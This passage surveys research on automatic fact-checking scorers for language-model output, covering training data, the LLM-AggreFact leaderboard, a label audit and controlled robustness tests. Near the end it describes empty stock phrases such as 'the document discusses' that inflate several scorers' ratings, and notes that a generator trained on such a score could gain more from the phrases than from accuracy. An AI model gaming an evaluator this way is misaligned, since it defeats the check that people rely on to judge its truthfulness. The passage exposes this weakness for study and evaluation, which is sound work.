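The test data came from a cleaned sample of LLM-AggreFact and three other sources. SciFact contains scientific claims, and Hover contains claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench collects complex cases from nine datasets, some of which require reading financial tables or structured data files. MiniCheck-7B held up well on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact but fell far behind on Hover and CoverBench, which are harder.

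To close the gap, Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 multi-hop examples from Wikipedia. A language model extracts a fact from one article, asks a question about it and answers the question from another article. For example, it might take the fact that computers run programs and ask what a program is. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that draws on the collected facts. The researchers create unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim, so the examples include claims that the articles contradict as well as claims that lack support.

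Their scorer, ClearCheck, is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these examples and 57,000 more from ANLI. The figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Model | AggreFact group | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with nine worked examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
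| Llama, ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck (ANLI and multi-hop) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

The multi-hop examples added 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, but only 0.3 on the AggreFact group. An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different scores for the same groups. There, MiniCheck-7B scores 60.0 on CoverBench and 76.8 on Hover, while ClearCheck scores about 68 and 84. The gaps are therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

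Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on two answers to each example, a bare verdict and a verdict preceded by step-by-step reasoning, both written by the 405-billion-parameter Llama. When they trained it on only the bare verdicts, its overall score was 80.9, no better than with ANLI alone, so the examples weren't enough by themselves. The finished model scores the same whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have helped during training.

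*ThinknCheck* (2026) also trains a small scorer on a larger model's reasoning, but uses real claims from the 30,400 human-labelled examples in LLM-AggreFact's development set. GPT-4o-mini wrote a line of reasoning and a verdict for each example, and the team dropped the 6,300 where its verdict differed from the human label. This probably removed many wrong labels, along with many of the hardest correctly labelled examples. The scorer also learns the labelling rules of the datasets in the benchmark's test set, so a good result there is weaker evidence of transfer than a good result from a scorer trained on synthetic data.

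### InFi-Check: errors written to order

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, returned to FactCC's approach of putting errors into correct claims, but used language models to make the edits. The models first write a correct summary of a document and find the sentences that support it. They then add one error of a chosen type. They may turn a forecast into a fact ("the company forecast growth" becomes "the company grew"), reverse cause and effect, or credit one person with what two people did. Each of the 15,660 examples includes the evidence and, where there is an error, its type, an explanation and a correction. In a sample of 100, annotators agreed that 95% of the inserted errors were valid.

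Bai and colleagues trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to produce all of this information.

| Test | Llama version | Qwen version | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, naming the error type (balanced accuracy) | 90.9 | 92.3 | 64.7 (GPT-4o) |
| Same error types, written by DeepSeek-V3.2 (balanced accuracy) | 80.7 | 81.5 | 45.3 (o3) |
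| Six human-labelled datasets, supported or not (macro F1) | 77.5 | 83.7 | 85.9 (GPT-5) |

The large lead on the first test is weak evidence of a general ability to detect errors, because a model that notices an error but labels it with the wrong type gets no credit, and only the two trained models had been trained on these types. Both lost about ten points when a different language model wrote the errors, so they had partly adapted to the models that generated their training data.

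The advantage nearly disappears on FRANK, which contains real mistakes by summarisers, labelled by humans and sorted into the same types. The Qwen version scored 77.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2, given a single example, scored 77.1. On the six human-labelled datasets, MiniCheck scored 81.4, between the two InFi-Check models. Those two had the same training data, so the gap of more than six points between them comes from the base model. The data still helped both considerably, as Llama scored 62.4 and Qwen 72.5 without it.

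As with ClearCheck, the form of the answers affected performance. When Bai and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on the same examples with just two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error", it did much worse on the six human-labelled datasets.

### Does a scorer learn only the skill its data exercises?

ClearCheck's results suggest that it does, because the multi-hop examples helped almost exclusively on multi-hop tests. On the AggreFact group, o1 was 4.6 points ahead of the ANLI-only model, and the new examples closed 7% of that gap, compared with 45% on CoverBench and 56% on Hover. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due only to the AggreFact group leaving less room for improvement. Wrong reference labels could make part of the remaining gap on the AggreFact group impossible to close, but they would have to account for most of it to explain the difference.

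FactCG's Flan-T5 version gives similar evidence, and the comparison is cleaner because the base model stayed the same. Its average at a fixed threshold didn't change, while its success rate in the deletion test rose from 29% to 32%.

Other results don't fit this pattern. What ClearCheck learned from training data containing Wikipedia prose carried over to CoverBench's tables and data files, which look nothing like it. FactCG's DeBERTa version gained most on AggreFact-CNN, 6.0 points at a fixed threshold, although that dataset wasn't designed to test multi-hop reasoning. However, its summaries do combine several facts, and the change of input format may also have contributed to the gain.

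MiniCheck is the hardest case for the idea that training data teaches the skill it was designed to teach. The team designed its data to teach models to combine evidence, yet on Hover, where claims require this, MiniCheck-7B did no better than a Llama model trained on ANLI alone. The comparison is imperfect because the two have different base models. MiniCheck's documents also average under 200 words, so the skill may not transfer to evidence from several articles. The largest measured benefit of MiniCheck's data was that a fixed threshold works on many kinds of document, which the team hadn't designed the data to achieve.

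The skill that the training data was designed to teach therefore only loosely predicts where a scorer will improve most. The base model and the kind of answer the scorer learns to give can matter as much, and most of these experiments changed at least one of them along with the data.

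## LLM-AggreFact: performance on human-labelled text, and errors in the labels

Most of the results in the previous section come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets with a public leaderboard. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets, and RAGTruth later became the eleventh. Ten of the eleven contain claims written by language models, including any unplanned errors, and the other, WiCE, contains sentences from Wikipedia. The collection leaves out datasets with deliberate errors, such as SummEdits. It also leaves out FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because its annotators may have checked the facts against different articles from the ones a scorer would see.

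| Dataset | Claims and contexts | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from four AI search engines, with the pages they cited | 1,088 | 27% |
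| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions, with retrieved or random documents | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions in 32 fields, with cited or retrieved documents | 3,702 | 20% |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning, with Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from language models' answers, with documents found afterwards | 1,566 | 76% |
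| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, with the documents they cite | 358 | 69% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data | 16,371 | 8% |

The share of unsupported claims depends heavily on how the claims were generated. In RAGTruth, the models were given the source text, and only 8% of their claims are unsupported. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, the models answered first and the evidence came from a later search. About three-quarters of those claims are unsupported, some perhaps only because the search found the wrong page.

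Annotators of five of the datasets could also mark a claim as partly supported. LLM-AggreFact counts these claims as unsupported, in line with the rule that one unsupported detail makes the whole claim unsupported. This gives all the datasets the same two labels, but it doesn't correct for any differences in how strictly their annotators judged claims.

### One average from eleven datasets

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy separately for each of the eleven datasets and averages the results. RAGTruth therefore supplies 56% of the test claims but one-eleventh of the score. AggreFact-CNN has the same weight, although it contains only 57 unsupported summaries. Classifying one more of these summaries correctly raises the overall average by 0.08 points, as much as classifying 265 more supported RAGTruth claims correctly.

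This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to reward scorers that work on many kinds of text. It also means that a few dozen labels can change the ranking of the leading systems.

### Fixed thresholds and the development split

The leaderboard tests systems without adjusting them to each dataset, so a scorer normally uses one threshold for all eleven. Researchers can instead choose a threshold for each dataset using the benchmark's development split, which contains a further 30,420 labelled claims. In *MiniCheck*, this raised SummaC-CV's average on the original ten datasets from 62.1 to 71.3 and reduced the gap between it and MiniCheck-FT5 from 12.6 points to 3.8.

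A fixed threshold is still the better test of transfer to text without labels. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, recommends exploring per-dataset thresholds in practice, but adds that the strongest language models gain little from them.

Developers can also use the development split to choose prompts and rules, as Hobbs and Hinson (2026) did in *GauntletScore*. GauntletScore is a commercial system that asks three models questions about each claim and combines their answers. While designing it, Hobbs and Hinson ran up to 6,206 development claims through the system. It averaged 80.07 on the batches they used for design, 79.26 on a fresh development batch and 79.51 on the test split.

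These figures are close together, so the rules don't seem to depend on particular claims. But all three come from the same eleven datasets, with the same annotation rules and kinds of document. They show that the system works on new claims from familiar sources, but are weak evidence of how well it would do on a twelfth dataset. Hobbs and Hinson accept that their rules may suit the style of these eleven. The test labels are also public, so even a system that never used the development split may have been trained on them.

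### The leaderboard in November 2026

The first seven rows below give Hobbs and Hinson's own result and the six leading published results, which they copied from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and checked again on 15 November. The last four rows come from *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) and cover some smaller or older systems.

| System | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
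|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 90.6 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe AI) | Not given | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
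| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | Not given | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 | 91.6 |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 60.1 | 88.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 88.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 8 billion | 76.5 | 67.0 | 76.6 | 59.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not public | 75.9 | 68.1 | 78.5 | 59.6 | 86.5 |
| HalluGuard-4B | 4 billion | 75.7 | 61.1 | 80.1 | 60.0 | 89.3 |

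The models with the highest published scores are *decision models*, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Companies sell them for many kinds of small decisions, such as routing a support request or checking a claim. A top score therefore no longer requires specialised training on context-claim pairs, although MiniCheck-7B, which has that training, is only about two points behind.

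GauntletScore's average has a 95% confidence interval from 78.47 to 80.53. The leaderboard gives no intervals, but the other systems were tested on the same claims, so their averages must be about as uncertain. The five best published systems are within one point of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points before rounding, which is less than a system's average would change if it classified one more unsupported summary in AggreFact-CNN correctly.

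The GauntletScore paper has two authors, both founders and shareholders of the company that sells the system. They froze the system before the test, ran the test split once and released a verdict for every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. But they keep the system's code, prompts, rules and the names of its three models secret, so outsiders can't rerun it or test it on other text.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of Jev on 37 datasets, with a fixed wording for each. On LLM-AggreFact, Jev averaged 78.6 at a threshold of 0.5, almost exactly its leaderboard score, and ranged from 59.8 on ExpertQA to 90.6 on REVEAL. The study's 346,009 requests cost less than $10 in total.

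On another task, Jev ranked malicious instructions above harmless text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 98.2, but the same threshold of 0.5 caught only half of them. Jev's good result on LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't guarantee that 0.5 will suit other documents.

Progress has been uneven across the datasets. At a fixed threshold, AlignScore got 66.0 on WiCE and 58.3 on ExpertQA. The best systems now reach 87.1 on WiCE but only about 60 on ExpertQA. Systems as different as AlignScore, GPT-4o and a 27-billion-parameter decision model all score about the same on ExpertQA, which suggests a problem in the data. Claims and contexts in REVEAL are short, averaging 11 and 103 words, which probably helps explain the scores near 90. Length can't be the only reason, since claims and contexts in FactCheck-GPT are about as short and the leading systems score 77 to 81 on it.

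### Accepting claims and catching errors

Two systems with the same balanced accuracy can make quite different mistakes. GauntletScore uses two decision models, Readers A and B, and a general-purpose language model, Reader C. Hobbs and Hinson also measured each reader alone, asking it once about the whole claim. The figures below come from a sample of 2,992 test claims, 272 from each dataset.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
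|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and B showed the same leniency on the full test split, where they accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught about 67% of unsupported ones.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. At their error rates on the full test split, Reader A would miss 33 of the unsupported claims and raise 98 false alarms, while GauntletScore would miss 23 and raise 163. GauntletScore would therefore miss ten fewer errors but raise 65 more false alarms, a tradeoff that the leaderboard average doesn't show. It may be worthwhile for a medical report but not for a chatbot.

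GauntletScore's strictness comes from how it combines the answers. It splits a claim into parts and has more than one reader check each part. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them by a limited amount for each answer. It counts a contradiction only if two readers agree. Reader C joins in unless Readers A and B are both confident that the claim is supported. A and B settled 20% of the test claims without Reader C, with 98.7% accuracy. The other 80% needed Reader C, which is slower and more expensive.

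On the full test split, GauntletScore was 1.66 points ahead of Reader A, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.53. About half of that lead comes from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore detected 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and Reader A detected 21. Checking a long summary piece by piece seems to help, as it did when *MiniCheck* split summaries into separate facts for AlignScore. On WiCE, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for Reader A. Many of the wrongly rejected claims were fair paraphrases or lacked only a trivial detail, according to an error analysis that AI agents carried out for Hobbs and Hinson.

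GauntletScore led Reader C by 0.37 points in the sample, with an interval from −0.66 to +1.37. Because that interval includes zero, GauntletScore's elaborate procedure has not been shown to be more accurate than asking one strong language model a single question, though it does record which part of a claim failed.

### HalluGuard and Granite Guardian

Smaller models still appeal to organisations that can't send documents to an outside company. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 gives a yes-or-no verdict, with written reasoning if the user wants it. HalluGuard, which is half its size, also gives a verdict and justifies it by referring to the context. Their average scores on LLM-AggreFact were 0.8 points apart.

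HalluGuard shows what machine-written training data adds to a recent base model. Bergeron and colleagues collected 86,024 web documents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each in one of 18 styles, so that the training text would look less like web pages. The same model then wrote one claim per document. Half the claims were meant to be supported by the document, a quarter to contradict it and a quarter to add information that wasn't in it.

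A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a tiny one from the same family each judged every claim and explained its verdict. Bergeron and colleagues kept only the examples where the larger model's verdict matched the intended label and two other language models both preferred its answer. They used these 75,360 examples to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour the larger model's answers over the tiny one's.

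Training raised the model's average from 73.8 to 75.7. Almost all of the gain came from WiCE, which rose by 11.2 points, and ClaimVerify, which rose by 8.8. Scores fell on five of the other nine datasets, with the largest drop, 3.8 points, on AggreFact-CNN. Contexts in WiCE and ClaimVerify average more than 1,600 words, so training may have improved the model's handling of long documents more than its general ability to judge support. Its teacher, the larger Qwen model, still scored higher, averaging 77.6, whereas TrueTeacher's student outperformed its teacher.

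HalluGuard's average fell to 67.6 when it answered without reasoning first. Bergeron and colleagues also trained a version only to imitate the larger model's answers, without the comparison to worse ones, and it averaged 48.1. That is below chance, which is odd because the model started at 73.8. The test counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so malformed answers may explain much of the drop.

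### Summaries from newer models

The two AggreFact datasets come from the 2022 study by Tang and colleagues, who grouped nine sets of annotated news summaries by how recent the summarisation model was. *MiniCheck* included only the newest group in LLM-AggreFact because scorers did worse on newer models' CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

That group is now old as well, since all eleven datasets had appeared by 2024 and the language models behind RAGTruth include GPT-4 and Llama 2. An average of 79 on this text may not hold for the output of current models, whose mistakes could be rarer and harder to spot. Tang and colleagues' result is a reason to expect somewhat lower scores, but it can't be used to estimate how much lower.

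### The ClearFacts audit

A low score can also mean that the labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues, who built ClearCheck, checked a sample from LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets and from SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. They had a language model remove claims that it couldn't interpret without the context, about 42% of the total, and then removed claims that copied the context. From the rest they drew 1,749 items, about half supported and half unsupported.

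Reading every item would have taken too long, so they searched for suspicious labels in three steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1) judged each item and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the dissenting model's explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the text. An item stayed on the list only if the explanation passed all three checks, which left 344.
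3. Two researchers read each of the 344 items together with the model's explanation. They noted whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

The two researchers changed a label if both found the model's reasoning correct and beyond debate, and kept it if both found the reasoning clearly wrong. They took a second look at some of their disagreements, then set the remaining items aside as ambiguous.

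| Outcome | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model's mistake | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not reviewed | 1,405 | 80.3% |

ClearFacts is the corrected set without the ambiguous items, which form GrayFacts. Most of the changes affected unsupported claims, which fell from 869 to 693, while supported claims rose from 872 to 897. In AggreFact-CNN, unsupported items fell by more than half, from 47 to 21, mostly because their labels were changed to supported, and supported items rose from 47 to 62.

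ExpertQA had the highest share of ambiguous items, 14 out of 100, and its unsupported items fell from 50 to 29. On the ExpertQA items in ClearFacts, the language model o1 had a macro F1 of 83.8. That score isn't comparable with the scores near 60 on the full dataset, because the filtering and the audit both removed difficult items, but it supports the suspicion that ExpertQA's labels lower the scores.

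### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by the main reason for doubt. The examples here use the context about the Mill Lane library, which reopened on 4 May after nine months of roof repairs that cost the town council £2.1 million.

| Kind | Share | Source of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The context is incomplete or only hints at the answer | "The library was closed for nine months" |
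| Linguistic | 29.6% | The wording is vague or has several meanings | "The library reopened after a long repair" |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim relies on a fact outside the context | "The repair used public money" |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable | "The repair cost £2 million" |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. Several kinds can occur together, as in an AggreFact-CNN item that depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Readers who know football accept the claim, but others may reject it.

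These are the disagreements that cause labelling shift, so results on such items depend partly on whose rules a scorer happens to share.

### How the audit changed the ranking

The table shows macro F1 over all 14 datasets, with each model's rank among the nine that Seo and colleagues compared. They left out the four models that helped find the suspicious items. None of the models received worked examples.

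| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

Every score rose after the audit, but MiniCheck-7B gained less than o1 (7.8 points against 12.7). MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth place partly because the ranking includes Hover and CoverBench, where it is weak. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets alone, it stayed second, with 86.7 against 88.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for o1, though its lead over o1 shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3.

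ClearCheck's 2.6-point lead over MiniCheck-7B, reported in the previous section, appears only on ClearFacts. On the original labels the two were nearly level, with ClearCheck at 73.6 and MiniCheck-7B at 73.4. Either the wrong labels had hidden a real improvement, or the audit favoured ClearCheck, which was trained on answers from one of the four models that chose the items for review.

### Did the audit favour language models?

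The researchers reviewed an item only if at least one of the four language models had disagreed with its label, so they missed any mistake that all four models shared with the annotator. Every correction therefore moved a label towards a language model's verdict. The researchers also read the model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them in close cases, but they rejected its reasoning outright in 68 cases, so they weren't simply approving it.

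Selection also explains much of the result on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels, far below random guessing. An item could enter GrayFacts only after a language model had disagreed with its label, so other language models were likely to disagree with it too. MiniCheck-7B judges claims rather differently from them, so its top score is not evidence that it handles ambiguity better. Seo and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low scores, that the datasets label ambiguous cases differently, which is probably true.

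The language model o1 accepted about 85% of the GrayFacts claims as supported and nearly always disagreed with the original labels, so most of these claims must have been labelled unsupported. In most of the audited disagreements, then, the models were more lenient than the annotators, which is consistent with the fall in unsupported items.

Part of that leniency came from the prompt. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on GrayFacts fell from about 85% to 62%, and its score on ClearFacts rose from 83.3 to 87.3. The examples improved all but one of the 12 language models. The four models used to find bad labels were not given examples, and with a better prompt they would have flagged a different set of items for the researchers to review. The leaderboard also tests language models without examples, so it may underestimate their ability.

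Some of the ambiguity is real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the items in ClearFacts but only 69.2% of those in GrayFacts, and this comparison doesn't involve the disputed labels. The two researchers who read each item initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

### Why 16% is not the error rate of the benchmark

Wrong and ambiguous labels together make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, where the true rate could be higher or lower. Four-fifths of the items had no human review, so some bad labels surely went undetected. The first filter also removed statements that seemed unclear, which probably made the sample cleaner than the full datasets.

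However, the filter was crude. When Seo and colleagues tried it on 100 claims from each dataset, it kept 94 from REVEAL but only 32 from LFQA and 15 from RAGTruth. Yet the leading systems score close to 90 on all three, except nimble-v4, which scores 82.7 on LFQA. A sentence that makes no sense alone, such as "She paid for it", can be easy to judge next to its source. In a related test in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims to stand alone. This changed 57% of the claims in LFQA, but GPT-4's average score across the benchmark stayed at 75.3 and MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 0.6 points.

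Balancing the labels, by contrast, raises the estimate. The audit changed labels most often on unsupported claims, which made up half of the sample but only 22% of the full test split. The share of wrong labels among all claims could therefore be well below 16%.

Errors in the labels still matter for the leaderboard, because balanced accuracy gives unsupported claims half of the weight however few there are. In AggreFact-CNN, half of the score depends on 57 "unsupported" labels, and the audit overturned or set aside most of the labels of this kind that it checked. GauntletScore's biggest advantage over Reader A comes from flagging 12 more of those 57 claims. Some of the 12 may be real errors that Reader A missed, and others may be accurate summaries that an annotator marked too strictly.

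## Controlled tests of what scorers respond to

A benchmark average shows how often a scorer agrees with annotators, but not why. A controlled test changes one thing in a claim, such as a date or the order of the sentences, and checks whether the score changes as it should. Testers know the right response in advance, so the result depends less on disputed labels.

### GO FIGURE's five conditions

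Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, listed five conditions that a factuality metric should meet and tested ten metrics against them.

| Condition | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Scores fall between those of a very bad and a very good summary | Compare with a random summary from the collection and with the article's own reference summary |
| Sensitivity | More errors mean a lower score | Put one, two or three errors into reference summaries |
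| Robustness | This holds for every kind of error | Repeat with wrong names and other entities, then with other errors |
| Generality | This holds for every kind of text | Repeat on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations |
| Human correlation | Scores follow human judgement | Compare with errors that people marked in 500 summaries by T5 |

The ten metrics included ROUGE, which counts shared words, and FEQA, which turns a summary into questions and answers them from the article. None of the ten was a trained scorer like those in the earlier sections.

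Gabriel and colleagues measured sensitivity as the correlation between the number of errors and the average score. With only three averages, any score that falls steadily has a correlation near −1, so the size of the fall is more informative. On XSum, FEQA averaged 27.9 for reference summaries and 1.2 for a random one. Three entity errors lowered the average to 15.8, but three errors of other kinds lowered it only to 26.1. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose as non-entity errors were added.

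The metrics did much worse on real errors. FEQA's correlation with the number of entity errors inserted in XSum summaries was −1.00, but its correlation with the errors that people marked in T5's XSum summaries was 0.04. The strongest result for any metric on those summaries was −0.17. Gabriel and colleagues had taken the types of inserted error from real summaries, so matching the types isn't enough to make artificial errors a good substitute. A controlled test can expose a weak metric, but a metric's success on one is only weak evidence that it can detect real errors. *Can we trust the judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language models' answers by corrupting correct ones.

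### How much surface features explain

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested more recent scorers. They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels without the text, using only surface features: how many word pairs and names the claim shares with the context, how similar their sentences are according to BERT, how many words and sentences are new, and how much shorter the claim is than the context.

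They then used the classifier to sort other human-labelled claims by difficulty. A claim is *easy* if the classifier labels it correctly and confidently, *hard* if it is confidently wrong, and *medium* if it is unsure. For the Mill Lane context, "The library reopened on 4 May" would probably be easy, because the claim copies the context and is supported. "The library reopened on 4 March" would probably be hard, because it copies almost as much of the context but is wrong.

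All six scorers' AUC fell as claims got harder. It dropped sharply for SummaC-CV and for QuestEval, which relies on questions and answers. AlignScore, MiniCheck-FT5, UniEval (a T5-based scorer) and a prompted GPT-4o-mini did better than those two on medium claims, but they also did poorly on hard ones.

This pattern fits a scorer that relies on surface features, but there are other explanations. A heavily reworded claim may be harder for any reader to check. Examples that humans labeled wrongly also tend to end up in the hard group, since the classifier may be confidently right where the annotator was wrong. Even a perfect scorer would lose accuracy on those examples.

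In an earlier version of the paper, Ramprasad and Wallace give figures for each scorer, with GPT-4 as the prompted model. They compared the scorers directly with a surface-feature classifier and trained a second set of classifiers to predict each scorer's output. The first three columns are AUCs, and the last is the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Scorer | Document summaries | Query-focused summaries | Dialogue summaries | Predictable from surface features |
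|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 81.6 | 80.4 | 58.1 | 0.52 |
| SummaC-CV | 81.3 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 0.66 |
| UniEval | 79.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 0.41 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 74.2 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | 86.9 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 85.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 0.46 |
| Surface features only | 76.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 | – |

The classifier came close to the older scorers, and beat two of them on dialogue, but scored 6 to 10 points below AlignScore and MiniCheck-FT5. It had the advantage of training on human labels, although these came from other datasets. The correlations in the last column don't prove that a scorer uses these features. Unsupported claims do contain more new words, so the features would partly predict even an ideal scorer's output.

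### Corrected errors and harmless edits

To separate cause from correlation, Ramprasad and Wallace tested how editing a summary changes its score. They took summaries with errors from GenAudit, a dataset that pairs each summary with a minimally corrected version. A good scorer should give the corrected version a higher score. They also had a GPT-4 model edit the faulty summaries in ways that should barely affect the score: paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, substituting synonyms, repeating words, reordering sentences, adding harmless negations and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. They checked only some of these edits, so a few may have changed the meaning.

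The table summarises the earlier version's descriptions of the average changes, which appear only as charts.

| Scorer | Error corrected | Irrelevant source sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | Large rise |
| SummaC-CV | Little or no rise | Large rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | About the same rise as for a correction |
| AlignScore | Clear rise | About the same rise as for a correction |
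| MiniCheck-FT5 | Clear rise | Smaller rise |
| GPT-4, prompted | Clear rise | Smaller rise |

The later version differs on one point, listing QuestEval with the prompted model as the two that don't overreact to the added sentence.

The added sentence is supported, so a score that measures the share of supported content should rise. AlignScore averages over sentences, so its score can rise while the original error remains, and better training data wouldn't change that.

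The scorers' response to negation is harder to defend. MiniCheck-FT5 and UniEval often gave much lower scores to rewordings that added negation but did not change the facts. For example, one edit replaced a writer who "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day with a writer who "did not realize" it was not on that day. AlignScore also responded strongly to a change that did not affect the facts, a comma missing from a number.

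### Phrases that raise scores

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for text that would raise a score without adding facts. They collected word pairs that were unusually common in each scorer's highest-scoring summaries, and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence claiming that the summary follows from the document.

SummaC-CV, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck-FT5 scored these phrases on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries they replaced. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. QuestEval's scores barely changed, and the prompted model's scores fell. When asked to explain its scores, the prompted model sometimes identified the phrase as misleading.

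The paper gives one example for each affected scorer, chosen for effect. The last column, added here, is the average of the first two.

| Scorer | Original claim | Phrase alone | Claim plus phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

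For UniEval and MiniCheck-FT5, the combined score is exactly the average. In these two examples, the model's only mistake may be accepting an empty phrase, which then raises the average despite the unsupported claim. Taking the lowest score instead would prevent the added phrase from raising the result. The scores from SummaC-CV and AlignScore rose by more than averaging alone would produce.

Ramprasad and Wallace found that, on 115 summaries, stock phrases alone raised scores three to eight times as much as replacing a small model's summaries with a larger model's. A generator trained to raise such a score could therefore gain more by using these phrases than by being accurate.

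Only some empty sentences raise scores. A general remark about complex topics lowered all the scores, but a disclaimer that interpretations may differ raised the scores from MiniCheck-FT5 and UniEval. The prompted model also gave the disclaimer a high score when it replaced the summary.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared the mistakes five scorers made on unedited examples from LLM-AggreFact's development split. They counted the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, for a total of 14. MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had almost the same average balanced accuracy but often flagged different claims.

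Godbole and Jia measured the overlap as the number of claims that both scorers flagged, divided by the number that at least one flagged. If two scorers each flag 10 claims and share 6, the overlap is 6/14, or 43%. MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo overlapped by less than 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and by less than 65% on 9. A developer studying a system's errors may therefore see quite different problems depending on which scorer they use.

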